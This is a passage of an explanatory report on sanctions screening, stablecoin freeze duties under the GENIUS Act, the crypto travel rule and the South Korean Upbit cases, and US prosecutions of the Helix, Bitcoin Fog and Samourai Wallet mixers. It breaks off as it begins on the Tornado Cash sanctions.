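OFAC penalizes firms for missing people on its sanctions list, but not for flagging innocent customers. Suppose a firm has a million customers, five of whom are on the list. A filter with a high threshold flags 500 people and catches four of the five, while one with a low threshold flags 20,000 and catches all five. At ten minutes each, the extra 19,500 alerts take 3,250 hours to review, but a firm that fears a penalty still has good reason to choose the low threshold. The innocent customers it flags then wait for their money, or lose their accounts because closing them costs less than checking.

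OFAC (2021) has a procedure for releasing funds that a bank froze because of mistaken identity, but it doesn't help people whom a bank refuses to serve. Recent federal pressure on banks that drop customers has mostly concerned claims that they closed accounts for political reasons. Gibson Dunn reports that prosecutors subpoenaed several of the largest US banks over such claims in June 2026.

The government can reduce false positives by publishing better data, since a date of birth or a registration number lets a filter rule out most people and companies that only share a listed name. OFAC has started to do this. In July 2026, it updated the identifying details of listed people and companies to reduce the burden on financial institutions, according to Willkie's *OFAC removes 84 parties from sanctions list as part of modernization initiative* (2026).

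### Stablecoins and the duty to be able to freeze

Sanctions law lets most companies design their software as they like and penalises the results. Congress instead requires specific technical abilities from companies that issue stablecoins for payments. Stablecoins are crypto-assets meant to keep a steady value, nearly always one US dollar. Under the GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, these issuers count as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, as FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) sets out. They must be technically able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law. They may issue coins only if they can also carry out a "lawful order" from a court or federal agency to seize, freeze or burn (destroy) coins, or to prevent their transfer.

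An issuer can do this because it writes the smart contract that records who holds its coins. It can make the contract check a list of blocked addresses before each transfer, and keep the key needed to add addresses to that list. The Act allows this kind of software to be issued only if somebody can stop it, so an immutable contract with no such function would not qualify, however well it worked.

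Issuers must also run an effective sanctions compliance programme. The proposed rule would be the first to impose that duty explicitly on a class of US persons, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An issuer could then break the law by having a poor programme even if no listed person ever used its coins, whereas a poor programme alone would not put Apple or Amazon in breach.

The proposal FinCEN and OFAC published in April 2026 treats an issuer's own customers differently from other holders of its coins. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that the main AML duties would cover the "primary market", where the issuer deals directly with a customer. In the "secondary market", holders pass coins to one another and the issuer is involved only through its smart contract. The ability to block, freeze and reject would have to cover both markets,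 but identity checks would cover only direct customers. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that US agencies proposed this limit because checking every holder would be unfeasible.

An issuer would thus have to be able to stop a payment between two strangers it had never identified. To make that workable, the proposal would require it to seize or freeze a coin or wallet only if the target can be identified with "reasonable particularity", according to Mondaq's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements* (2026). That protects an issuer from vague orders, but it does not clearly settle whether the issuer itself would violate sanctions if nobody noticed a listed person's transfer.

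The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its main stablecoin rules in October 2026 but left the AML and sanctions parts for later, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). FinCEN and OFAC proposed giving issuers 12 months to comply once their own rules are final, so the Act may be in force for much of 2027 before the detailed rules take effect.

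Commenters told the Treasury that the upfront costs would be significant, especially for new issuers, though some expected clearer rules to save money later. Over-blocking is also worse with freezing. An exchange often keeps many customers' coins at one address, so an issuer that freezes the address to stop one thief also blocks everyone else with coins there. The thief may also have already swapped the coins for a crypto-asset with no issuer that could be ordered to freeze it.

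## The travel rule: identity information attached to payments

A stablecoin issuer that has to block sanctioned payments usually can't tell whether a payer or payee it doesn't know is on a sanctions list. The travel rule, the main attempt to attach names to such payments, requires the firm sending a transfer to pass the payer's and payee's identity details to the firm receiving it. Both firms can then screen the names, and investigators can later ask either one who was involved.

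### From bank wires to blockchains

US regulators wrote the rule for bank wires in the mid-1990s. Several banks may handle one international wire, and a bank in the middle of the chain has never met the payer or the payee. The rule therefore made each bank include the customer's details in the payment order it passed on. According to Mondaq, this was meant to give law enforcement ready access to basic information about the parties. FATF added a similar requirement to its international standard after the attacks of September 2001 and extended it to crypto firms in June 2019.

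FATF (2026), in its seventh update on how countries apply its standards to crypto, defines the duty as obtaining, holding and transmitting identity information "immediately and securely". This is harder for a crypto exchange than for a bank, which can put names in the same message that orders the payment. A blockchain transfer carries only addresses and an amount, so the industry had to build a separate channel for the names, and the transfer goes through even if the names never arrive.

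### One transfer, step by step

Suppose Mina, a customer of an exchange in Chicago, wants to send $5,000 in bitcoin to Tomás, who has an account at an exchange in Madrid. She types in the bitcoin address he gave her. The Chicago exchange checked her identity when she joined, so it has her name and home address, but it does not know whose bitcoin address she has typed. It asks her for Tomás's name and the name of his exchange. It may also ask the Madrid exchange whether the address is one of its own, or pay a blockchain analysis company to estimate who controls it.

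The Chicago exchange must then check that the Madrid exchange has a licence and can keep Mina's data safe. If it meets both conditions, the Chicago exchange sends it Mina's name, account number and postal address, Tomás's name and crypto address, and the amount and date. Each exchange screens the names against sanctions lists. The Madrid exchange also checks that the crypto address belongs to a customer called Tomás.

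The Chicago exchange should release the coins only after this, because nobody can reject a confirmed blockchain transfer. If the coins arrive first, the Madrid exchange can only refuse to credit Tomás and send the coins back. Both exchanges keep the records for five years.

Each exchange verifies its own customer and relies on the other to do the same. If Tomás uses an unhosted wallet instead, there is no exchange at the other end to receive the message or confirm his name. The Chicago exchange can write down what Mina says about him, and US rules let it send the coins. For transfers above €1,000, an EU exchange must also assess whether its own customer controls the unhosted wallet. This helps when people move coins to themselves but does little to identify a stranger.

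### Thresholds

| | Smallest transfer fully covered |
|---|---|
| United States | $3,000 |
| FATF standard | $1,000 |
| South Korea | 1 million won (about $690), until early 2027 |
| European Union | No minimum since 30 December 2024 |

FATF expects firms to collect names and wallet addresses even for transfers below $1,000, though firms need not verify them unless they suspect something. The US threshold is $3,000, according to King & Spalding's *FinCEN Proposes Lower Travel Rule Thresholds for Fiat and Virtual Currencies*, and the rule requires nothing below it. Someone with $30,000 to send could therefore split it into eleven transfers, each below the threshold. An exchange that noticed the pattern should file a suspicious activity report, but the receiving exchange would get no names.

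The threshold also affects ordinary transfers. About 60% of crypto transfers between South Korean firms were below 1 million won in the second half of 2025, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Rules Change Proposed on VASPs to Strengthen Registration and Anti-money Laundering Requirements* (2026).

### Upbit and the small transfers

The best documented dispute over what an exchange must do below the threshold also comes from South Korea. Dunamu runs Upbit, the country's leading crypto exchange. Korean law forbids exchanges to deal with crypto firms that have not registered with the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), the national AML authority. In February 2025 the FIU found that Upbit had handled 44,948 transfers involving 19 unregistered overseas firms. It reprimanded Dunamu's chief executive and ordered a three-month partial suspension, as Asia Business Daily's *FIU Suspends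 Upbit Operations for 3 Months and Issues Warning to CEO* reported. The suspension would have stopped new customers from moving crypto in or out.

The travel rule determined what Dunamu could know about its counterparties, although the FIU did not accuse it of failing to send travel rule data. For transfers of 1 million won or more, an exchange had to identify the counterparty to exchange information with it, so it had a chance to notice an unregistered firm. For smaller transfers, it might see only an address. Dunamu maintained that it had followed the rule and that most of the transfers were below the threshold, according to Coinlive's *Upbit Operator Fined Over ₩35 Billion For Major Anti-Money Laundering Failures*.

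On 9 April 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled Dunamu's business suspension. According to Oh in the Korean outlet DigitalToday, the court found the rules clear for transfers of 1 million won or more but not specific enough for smaller ones. A suspension, unlike a simple fine, requires intent or gross negligence. Dunamu had collected undertakings from customers and run a monitoring system for small transfers (Financial News' *Court Sides With Dunamu in FIU Sanction Case* (2026)). The court doubted that the monitoring could block every unregistered firm, but it found no gross negligence because Dunamu had taken its own measures when the regulator had given no specific guidance (Financial News' *Dunamu Wins Lawsuit to Overturn Business Suspension* (2026)).

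The Irish regulator had been in a better position against Coinbase Europe because it could quote published guidance. The FIU was trying to punish Dunamu for a weak filter without having specified what a good filter should do.

The FIU appealed. At the first appeal hearing, on 29 October 2026, its lawyers argued that Dunamu had known it might break the ban and, given its size, could have done far more to prevent this. Dunamu answered that it had told the FIU in advance when it would start blocking small transfers to unregistered firms. *두나무·FIU 항소심 첫 변론…'미신고 사업자 거래 차단 의무' 공방* (홍, 2026) reports that the court set the next hearing for 3 December.

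Coinone, a smaller exchange, is fighting a similar suspension. Its lawyer told the court on 25 November that about a million of its withdrawals below 1 million won had gone to addresses it could not identify, and that investigators had linked only about 0.23% of these to unregistered firms (임 (2026), in *코인원 "두나무도 영업정지 처분 취소 받아"…法 "두나무 2심 지켜보겠다*). That is roughly 2,300 transfers. If Coinone had blocked all withdrawals to unidentified addresses, it would have stopped more than 400 other transfers for each one that investigators linked to an unregistered firm. This comparison slightly favors Coinone, since nobody has shown that the other transfers were all lawful. The FIU replied that being unable to identify an address was no excuse for doing nothing, and questioned whether an exchange needs guidance before it can obey a ban. The judges said they would watch the Dunamu appeal.

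The FIU may have a stronger case against a third exchange, Bithumb, over 45,772 transfers with 18 unregistered firms. Asia Business Daily reported that the FIU had sent Bithumb three official requests to stop such dealings, which makes it harder for the exchange to plead ignorance. Courts have paused the suspensions of all three exchanges while the cases continue.

Dunamu also faces a fine of 35.2 billion won (about $24 million), which the FIU announced in November 2025. MLex (2025) attributes it to about 5.3 million failures in customer checks, 3.3 million failures to restrict trading until checks were complete, and 15 missed SARs. The fine was not for travel rule violations.

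The government has since rewritten the rules that the court found lacking. Under a decree that the cabinet approved on 11 August 2026, the travel rule will cover transfers of every size between registered Korean firms, and the receiving firm will itself have to obtain the sender's information. That change alone would not have covered Upbit's transfers, because the firms on the other side were overseas and unregistered. A separate part of the decree allows transfers to overseas firms and private wallets only on certain conditions, such as when the overseas firm is low-risk or the sender and recipient are the same person, and bans high-risk transfers. Exchanges must report any transfer to an overseas firm or private wallet of 10 million won or more to the FIU, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Rules Change Approved to Strengthen Registration and Anti-Money Laundering Requirements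 of VASPs* (2026). These provisions take effect six months after the government promulgates the decree.

### Many laws, few inspections

In FATF's 2026 survey, 83% of the jurisdictions that answered the question (91 of 109) had passed travel rule legislation, up from 73% (85 of 117) in 2025. The number with a law rose by only six, and about half of the ten-point rise came from the drop in respondents. FATF did not verify the answers, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network did not respond to the survey.

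The results of FATF's formal assessments are much weaker. By April 2026 assessors had examined 149 jurisdictions, and 43 of them met or mostly met the criterion that covers preventive measures, including the travel rule. Some of those assessments predate the current laws, so the true figure is probably between the two.

Supervision is weaker still. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 (60%) had never issued a finding or directive or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action focused on the rule, although the summary of the same FATF document puts the share at "almost half". FATF explains that many of the laws are new and that supervisors may be working with firms privately or have cases in progress, but it still calls the gaps "a serious concern".

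Uneven adoption causes trouble even for a firm that wants to comply. Suppose the Madrid exchange were in a country with no travel rule. It would have no legal duty to receive Mina's details, and it might lack a system to read them or fail to protect them. The Chicago exchange could send the data anyway and risk a leak, send the coins without the data and risk a penalty, or refuse the transfer and lose the customer to a less careful competitor. The industry calls this the "sunrise issue" because the rule, like sunrise, arrives in different countries at different times.

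Notabene, a company that sells travel rule software, argues that the problem has shifted from whether a country has a law to whether anyone checks compliance. Notabene would benefit from stricter checks, but FATF's figures support its point. A firm in a country with a law but no inspections can ignore incoming messages at little risk, and the sending firm can't easily tell whether it was ignored or there was a technical fault. Requiring firms to refuse transfers when the other firm doesn't answer would at least put pressure on unresponsive firms, though much of the harm would fall on customers of honest exchanges in slower countries.

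### The American withdrawals

South Korea and the EU extended the travel rule to small transfers, but US regulators dropped two proposals from late 2020 that would have widened their own.

The first concerned unhosted wallets. FinCEN (2020) proposed that banks and money transmitters report certain transactions with such wallets above $10,000, much as they already report large cash transactions, and keep records modelled on the travel rule for those above $3,000. FinCEN initially gave the public 15 days to comment. On 5 October 2026 FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal, together with one on mixers, citing the comments it had received, the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and the need for "fit-for-purpose" crypto rules.

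The second proposal, from FinCEN and the Federal Reserve, would have cut the travel rule threshold from $3,000 to $250 for international transfers and left it unchanged for domestic ones (FinCEN). It covered ordinary money as well as crypto. The agencies withdrew it on 6 November 2026. Halvorsen (2026), in *FinCEN and Fed drop $250 crypto Travel Rule proposal*, reports FinCEN's reasons: the proposal had been idle for more than five years, the industry had changed, and a new version would need fresh public comment.

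The proposal withdrawn in November would also have given part of the industry the clarity it wanted by writing crypto into the rule's definition of "money". Morrison Foerster (2020) called this the first recognition of virtual currency in the Bank Secrecy Act regulations. The Chamber of Digital Commerce (2020), a trade association, disliked the definition and opposed the $250 threshold as costly and stricter than FATF's, but agreed that the rule's application to crypto had been unclear. FinCEN has said in guidance since 2019 that the travel rule covers crypto transfers. Guidance is easier to challenge in court than a regulation, so an exchange that FinCEN penalised for ignoring the rule could argue that it doesn't cover crypto, an argument the 2020 proposal might have prevented.

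### Privacy

Coin Center, a crypto policy group in Washington, objected that the $250 threshold would subject more ordinary transactions to "warrantless financial surveillance". The law would require firms to collect the records, and investigators could usually get them without a warrant. The US Supreme Court accepted that arrangement for bank records in 1976, so the objection is stronger as a policy argument than as a constitutional one. Morrison Foerster also noted that money transmitters would have had to collect Social Security numbers from everyone who sent $250 or more abroad, and every firm that stores such data becomes a target for thieves.

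The objection is stronger for crypto. A bank that receives a wire learns about one payment, but anyone who learns that an unhosted wallet belongs to Mina can look up every payment she has made from that address, and some she will make in future. Exchanges reduce the risk by paying out of pooled addresses, but a rule that makes customers name the owners of private wallets would expose those owners' payments.

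According to Mondaq, the agencies replied that the lower threshold would preserve records useful to law enforcement and national security. FinCEN also argued that criminals had moved to smaller transfers, partly to stay below the thresholds. Supporters can add that travel rule data stays with the two firms unless somebody asks for it, whereas the unhosted-wallet proposal would have sent reports on lawful transactions straight to the government. The privacy case is therefore considerably stronger against the wallet proposal than against the travel rule. It is less clear whether privacy concerns justify a $3,000 threshold, since FATF and the EU ask for names on much smaller transfers, and the harm depends mostly on how well firms protect what they collect.

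### When there is no firm

All of these rules, including the ones the US abandoned, put the duty on a firm. Even the wallet proposal would have covered transactions with an unhosted wallet only when they went through a bank or a money transmitter. Once Tomás holds his coins in his own wallet, he can pay someone else's unhosted wallet, and no regulated firm has to identify either person or file a SAR. FATF describes this as a structural gap.

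Governments know little about the scale of direct transfers between unhosted wallets. In FATF's survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these transfers called it high, but only 31 of 133 collected and assessed market data on them. FATF could not produce a definitive estimate itself because figures from different companies varied so much.

An investigator can trace coins on the public ledger to an exchange and ask for the customer's name there. But the coins may have passed through many wallets by then, and the exchange can identify only the person who cashed out. The travel rule can require names when a regulated firm handles each end of a payment. If there is a firm at only one end, it relies on its customer for the other party's name, and between two unhosted wallets nobody has a duty to ask. An identifier for an AI agent that held its own keys would have the same weakness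 unless some firm had to check it.

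## Mixers run by an operator: Helix, Bitcoin Fog and Samourai Wallet

Investigators can use the public ledger to trace coins that move between unhosted wallets, but mixers make the ledger much less useful. A typical mixer pays each customer in other customers' coins, at new addresses and often after a delay. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that mixers have benign uses, such as disguising aid to Ukrainians under siege. An employee paid in bitcoin may also not want the employer to see where the money goes next.

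Some mixers are businesses, with a person who runs the servers and collects the fees. US authorities have treated these people as money transmitters, which would require them to register, identify their customers and file suspicious activity reports. A mixer that did all this could still hide payments from the public but not from investigators, and it would lose much of its appeal.

### FinCEN's line between a service and a tool

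On 9 May 2019 FinCEN published guidance (FIN-2019-G001) on how its rules apply to crypto businesses. Under the guidance, a business that takes in coins and sends them on in a way that prevents tracing is a money transmitter, because it still passes on value even if it hides where that value came from. FinCEN calls such a business an anonymising service provider. FinCEN doesn't treat a supplier of anonymising software as a money transmitter, relying on an existing exemption for people who provide the communication or network services that money transmitters use.

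If Priya writes a mixing program and puts it online for anyone to download, she is not a money transmitter, even if criminals download it. If Owen installs her program on a server, invites strangers to send him coins and keeps 2%, he is a money transmitter, even though he wrote none of the code and the program handles every payment automatically. Coin Center had long argued for this distinction and welcomed the clarity it gave to "mere developers".

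FinCEN compared automated services to crypto kiosks, machines that take a customer's banknotes and send bitcoin to an address. A kiosk's owner is a money transmitter even though no employee takes part in the sale. FinCEN applied the same reasoning to decentralised applications, which run on a blockchain or similar network instead of one company's computers. If such a program accepts and transmits value, the definition of money transmitter can cover the program, its owners or operators, or both, whether or not anyone makes a profit. Writing the program does not by itself make the developer a money transmitter.

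Listing the program itself is odd, since it can't register with FinCEN or hire a compliance officer. FinCEN's regulations place duties on persons, a term that includes companies, informal groups and anything else the law treats as a legal person. In practice the duty has to fall on whoever owns or operates the program. The kiosk comparison works well when somebody has control over the program like that of a kiosk's owner, who can empty the machine or unplug it. FinCEN did not explain who the operator would be if nobody had that control.

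For wallets, FinCEN's guidance considers who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether the intermediary has total independent control over the value. Some wallets need two keys to move coins, one held by the customer and one by a company. FinCEN said that a company that only provides such a wallet and holds the second key is not a money transmitter. This became important when prosecutors charged the founders of a mixer that held no keys.

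### Helix

Larry Harmon, from Ohio, ran Helix from 2014 to 2017. Helix took bitcoin from customers and sent different bitcoin, minus a fee, to an address they chose. Harmon connected the service to AlphaBay, then one of the largest darknet markets (sites that people reach through anonymising software, often to buy drugs).

In October 2020 FinCEN imposed a $60 million penalty on Harmon, its first against a bitcoin mixer. It found that Harmon had failed to register, had no AML programme and had not filed SARs on at least 2,464 suspicious transactions. Helix had handled more than 1.2 million transactions, and Harmon had deleted customer information. FinCEN also said that Harmon had advertised Helix to people who wanted to buy illegal goods anonymously. The advertising made the violations look wilful, but Harmon was a money transmitter only because he accepted and sent bitcoin.

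Harmon had already contested that status in a criminal case in Washington, arguing that Helix transmitted nothing to another person or place because it only returned bitcoin to the user who had sent it. The court disagreed in an opinion of 24 July 2020. According to Zaslowsky, a partner at Baker McKenzie, the court found it sufficient that Helix received bitcoin in order to send it to another location or person and so mask its source. Although the same customer may well have sent and received the bitcoin, it had still gone to another location.

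This seems right, because a courier who collects a parcel from a customer's office and leaves it at the customer's house has still transported it. If the court had accepted Harmon's argument, a mixer could have avoided the licensing law by making customers promise to withdraw only to their own addresses, a promise nobody could check.

Harmon pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiracy to launder money and later testified for the government against the alleged operator of Bitcoin Fog. He received a three-year sentence in November 2024.

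### Bitcoin Fog

Bitcoin Fog opened in 2011 and ran for about ten years. It also took customers' coins into its own wallets. Its founder announced it on a bitcoin forum under a pseudonym and promised that nobody could prove a connection between a deposit and a withdrawal.

US agents arrested Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. In March 2024 a jury in Washington convicted him of conspiracy to launder money, money laundering, running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and transmitting money without a licence under District of Columbia law. The court sentenced him to 12 years and six months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*. It also ordered him to forfeit about $395.6 million and the Bitcoin Fog wallet.

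It is less clear than the sentence suggests how much of the money was criminal. After the verdict, the Justice Department said that the mixer had moved nearly $400 million, most of it from darknet markets. The Rage, a news site that covers financial privacy, gives the government's figures as about $336 million in total and $78 million tied to darknet markets, which is less than a quarter. The government may have been counting different things, such as only the coins that came straight from a market. Even the lower figure is a lot of drug money, but it would mean that most of the coins came from sources that investigators had not tied to those markets.

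An undercover agent tested Bitcoin Fog in 2019, according to a sworn *Statement of Facts* by Devon Beckett, a criminal investigator at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The agent wrote to the site's administrator that the coins came from selling ecstasy. Nobody replied, and Bitcoin Fog processed the payment. One of the laundering counts concerned this test. The message is weaker evidence of knowledge than it first appears, because it is hard to tell from the payment whether the operator had read it or whether the software would have treated any deposit the same way. Prosecutors also had evidence of years of darknet deposits and the site's own advertising.

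Sterlingov said he had been a customer of Bitcoin Fog but had never run it, so the trial depended heavily on tracing. Investigators followed the payments for the site's domain through several accounts back to him, and they used commercial blockchain analysis software to link coins to the mixer. The defence objected that nobody had properly measured how often the software was wrong.

On appeal, the lawyers argued mainly about venue, the rule that a federal crime must be tried in a district where it was committed. Sterlingov had lived in Sweden. The government tied the case to Washington by pointing to undercover agents there who had used the service.

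The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the Bitcoin Fog operator's conviction on 25 September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found his conduct adequately tied to the district and the forensic evidence reliable enough to connect him to the mixer. Operators of online services will now find it harder to object that they never worked in the place where they are on trial. One worry is that law enforcement agents can choose the court by choosing where they log in. But a service open to the whole world does business wherever its customers are, and an operator who wanted to avoid American courts could have tried to refuse American users.

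### Samourai Wallet

Harmon and the operator of Bitcoin Fog could have stolen every coin their customers sent, but Samourai Wallet's founders could not, because the app kept each user's keys on the user's phone.

Samourai's main mixing feature, Whirlpool, combined the coins of five users in one blockchain transaction. Each user put in the same amount and received the same amount at a new address, so an outsider could not tell which output belonged to which user. If each of those five coins then entered a separate mix with four others, a given user's original coin could be any of 25 outputs. Each user's phone checked the transaction and signed its own part, and the coins never passed through an address that Samourai could spend from.

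But the five phones relied on a server, run by Samourai, that grouped users, assembled the joint transaction and managed the mix. The company charged a fee. The founders had no custody of the coins, but they could stop the service. When the authorities seized Samourai's servers in April 2024, users kept their coins but could no longer mix them through Samourai.

Prosecutors charged Samourai Wallet's chief executive, Keonne Rodriguez, and its chief technology officer, William Lonergan Hill, with conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. In July 2025 both pleaded guilty to the second charge, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Rodriguez received the maximum that November (Bitcoin Magazine, *Samourai Wallet CEO Sentenced to Five Years*). Hill, who was 67, received four years (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years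 in Money-Laundering Case*, 2025). *Samourai Wallet Duo Pled Guilty Hill Gets 4 Not 5 Years* (Lee, 2025) mentions his autism in its headline. The two men forfeited more than $6.3 million in fees, and each had to pay a $250,000 fine, according to The Record.

The plea concerned a business that knowingly transmitted criminal proceeds, the form of the offence that the Justice Department still prosecutes. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) puts those proceeds at more than $237 million. Prosecutors had strong evidence that the founders knew they were handling criminal proceeds. Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin" in a private message, and Hill had recommended Whirlpool on a darknet forum to people asking how to clean dirty coins.

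Prosecutors had a harder time with the claim that Samourai was a money transmitting business. In August 2023, eight months before the arrests, they asked FinCEN staff about it. According to the prosecutors' note of the call, the staff said Samourai's lack of custody strongly suggested it was not the kind of business that had to register. The defence learned of the call in April 2025 and complained to the judge that prosecutors had held back evidence that favoured the defendants. Prosecutors replied that the staff had given informal, individual opinions, that FinCEN itself had taken no position, and that they had disclosed the call well before trial.

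The staff's view was a natural reading of the 2019 guidance. If a company that holds one of two keys is not a money transmitter, a company that holds none has an even stronger case for not being one. According to Foley & Lardner, market participants generally assumed before 2023 that platforms without custody did not have to register with FinCEN. The Seoul court cancelled Dunamu's suspension because the regulator had not specified what the exchange should do. Rodriguez and Hill, by contrast, could argue that FinCEN had specified who must register and that they did not have to.

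Prosecutors would have replied that the exemption protects people who supply tools, and that Samourai did more than that. It ran a server that every Whirlpool mix depended on, and it took a fee. Section 1960 also has its own definition of money transmitting, which includes transferring funds for the public "by any and all means" and does not mention custody. So the question was whether Samourai transferred the funds or only helped users transfer them. The guilty pleas left this undecided, and neither the 2019 guidance nor the statute answers it clearly.

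| | Helix | Bitcoin Fog | Samourai Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could spend customers' coins | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ran the servers and took fees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of knowledge | Link to AlphaBay, advertising | Darknet deposits, message from agent | Founders' own messages |
| How the criminal case ended | Guilty plea | Jury verdict, upheld on appeal | Guilty pleas |
| Prison term | 3 years | 12.5 years | 5 and 4 years |

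Of the first three rows, only custody changes. It had little effect on whether people went to prison, but it mattered to the legal argument. With Helix and Bitcoin Fog, holding the coins made the operator a money transmitter, and knowledge then supported the laundering charges. The case against Samourai had to rely much more on evidence of knowledge. The prison terms are a poor guide to how seriously the courts took custody, because Harmon cooperated and the Samourai founders pleaded guilty to an offence with a five-year limit.

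I think control over the server is a better reason to hold Samourai's founders responsible than the claim that they transmitted anything, because they could have used the server to refuse coins. The company that ran the equivalent server for Wasabi, a rival wallet that also left keys with its users, announced in 2022 that it would refuse some coins it linked to crime. A rule based on that control would also have been fairer to the founders, because they could have read it in advance and decided whether to screen coins or shut down. But the rule would have to specify how much screening is enough. Screening would also produce the same false positives as it does at an exchange, and the operator would have only coins and addresses, with no customer names to check them against.

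### The withdrawn mixer rule

FinCEN also tried a method that did not require finding an operator. Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank, a country or a class of transactions to be "of primary money laundering concern" and require US financial firms to take special measures. In October 2023 FinCEN proposed using it against crypto mixing with a foreign connection, the first time it had proposed this for a class of transactions.

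The proposal would have required banks, exchanges and other covered firms to report, within 30 days, any transaction that they knew, suspected or had reason to suspect involved mixing of this kind. It would not have banned mixing. The report would have included the customer's name, address and date of birth, the wallet addresses and the mixer. A suspicion of mixing would have been enough to require a report, whatever the amount, whereas a SAR depends on a suspicion of crime.

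FinCEN argued that North Korean hackers and ransomware gangs relied on mixers and that mixers almost never reported anything themselves. Mixer customers often cash out through an exchange, though, so the exchange can see coins arriving from a mixer. FinCEN's proposal, since scrapped, was meant to fight ransomware (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). Because the duty would have fallen on the exchange, it would have applied equally to coins from Helix, from Samourai or from smart contracts with no operator, such as the mixer Tornado Cash, and nobody would have had to settle what counts as transmitting.

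Crypto businesses and privacy groups objected most to FinCEN's definition of mixing, which covered obscuring the source, destination or amount of a transaction with any technology. Its examples included splitting payments and using an address only once. Many bitcoin wallets routinely create a new address for each payment as a precaution, so an exchange that read the definition literally could have reported a large share of its ordinary customers. The limit to foreign mixing would have helped little, because an exchange usually can't tell where a mixer is, and a cautious one would report every case.

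FinCEN could have answered this objection by narrowing the definition to services that pool different people's coins. That would have done less to answer the privacy objection. A customer who used a mixer to hide a salary from an ex-husband would still have ended up in a government database without being suspected of a crime. Exchanges might also have refused all mixed coins to avoid the paperwork, as banks drop customers who cost too much to check. The effect would have been close to a ban, which FinCEN had not proposed.

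FinCEN withdrew the proposal on 5 October 2026, together with the one on unhosted wallets. It gave the same general reasons for both and did not say which objections had persuaded it. Exchanges must still file a SAR when mixed coins give them reason to suspect a crime, but they have to judge for themselves how much the mixing counts. As a result, one exchange may report a customer who deposits coins from a mixer, while another accepts coins from the same mixer without filing a report.

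## Sanctions on software: Tornado Cash and the Van Loon ruling

FinCEN's mixer rule would have made exchanges report mixed coins without putting any duties on the mixers. OFAC acted more directly in August 2022, when it put Tornado Cash itself, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain that consists largely of smart contracts, on the sanctions list. Two years later a federal appeals court held that OFAC had exceeded its powers, because the law lets it block only property and nobody can own an immutable smart contract.

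### How Tornado Cash works

Programmers including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019. The main contracts are pools that each accept deposits of one fixed size, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency). As in Samourai's Whirlpool, the fixed size prevents anyone from using the amounts to match withdrawals to deposits.

Suppose Lena deposits 100 ether and her software gives her a secret note. A week later she asks the pool to pay 100 ether to a new address, and her computer uses the note to produce what Foley & Lardner calls a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that she made one of the deposits without revealing which. The contract checks the proof, records that the note has been used, and pays. An observer learns only that one of the pool's depositors has withdrawn money. If Lena were the only depositor, the observer would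 know the withdrawal was hers, so the mixer needs many people to use it at once to provide privacy.

At first the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which left at least 20 contracts immutable, including the pools. But people kept running other parts of the system, mostly because of a problem with fees. Every Ethereum transaction requires a network fee. Lena's new address is empty, so it cannot pay the fee, and sending it ether from her old address would reveal the link she wanted to hide. A relayer solves this by submitting the withdrawal and paying the network fee, and it deducts its costs and a charge from the amount withdrawn. It never has custody of her money.

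The developers also created a token called TORN. Relayers had to lock up some TORN to join an official registry. Holders who locked up their TORN, which most never did, could vote in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by token vote, and could receive a share of relayers' fees.

| Part | What it did | Who could change or stop it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held deposits and paid withdrawals | Nobody |
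| Website | Gave users an easy way to reach the pools | Whoever ran the site |
| Relayers | Submitted withdrawals for a fee | Each relayer's operator |
| Relayer registry | Listed relayers and collected fees | The DAO |
| Governance contract | Held locked tokens for voting | The DAO |

### The listing and its revision

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) puts the money laundered through the mixer since 2019 at more than $7 billion and names three thefts. The largest, by the North Korean state hacking team Lazarus Group, accounted for $455 million. The three add up to about $559 million, or 8% of the total, and Treasury did not break down the rest.

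OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash under a 2015 executive order against people who support serious foreign cyberattacks. President Obama had issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most US sanctions. OFAC identified Tornado Cash by its website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, and barred Americans from using any of them. Treasury also complained that the mixer had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls against launderers. By then nobody could have added controls to the pools, although whoever ran the website could have screened people who reached the pools through it.

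OFAC can list only a "person", which its rules define as an individual or an entity, and a set of programs is not obviously either. On 8 November 2022 it withdrew its first listing of Tornado Cash and issued a second. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022) adds support for North Korea's government as a ground for the listing, and calls Tornado Cash "an entity" that provides mixing through smart contracts. OFAC described this entity as an organisation made up of the founders, other developers and the DAO. It had not listed any of these people individually, according to WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated ‘Tornado Cash person’*. The contracts would then be the organisation's property, as a ship might belong to a listed company.

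### Deposits nobody asked for

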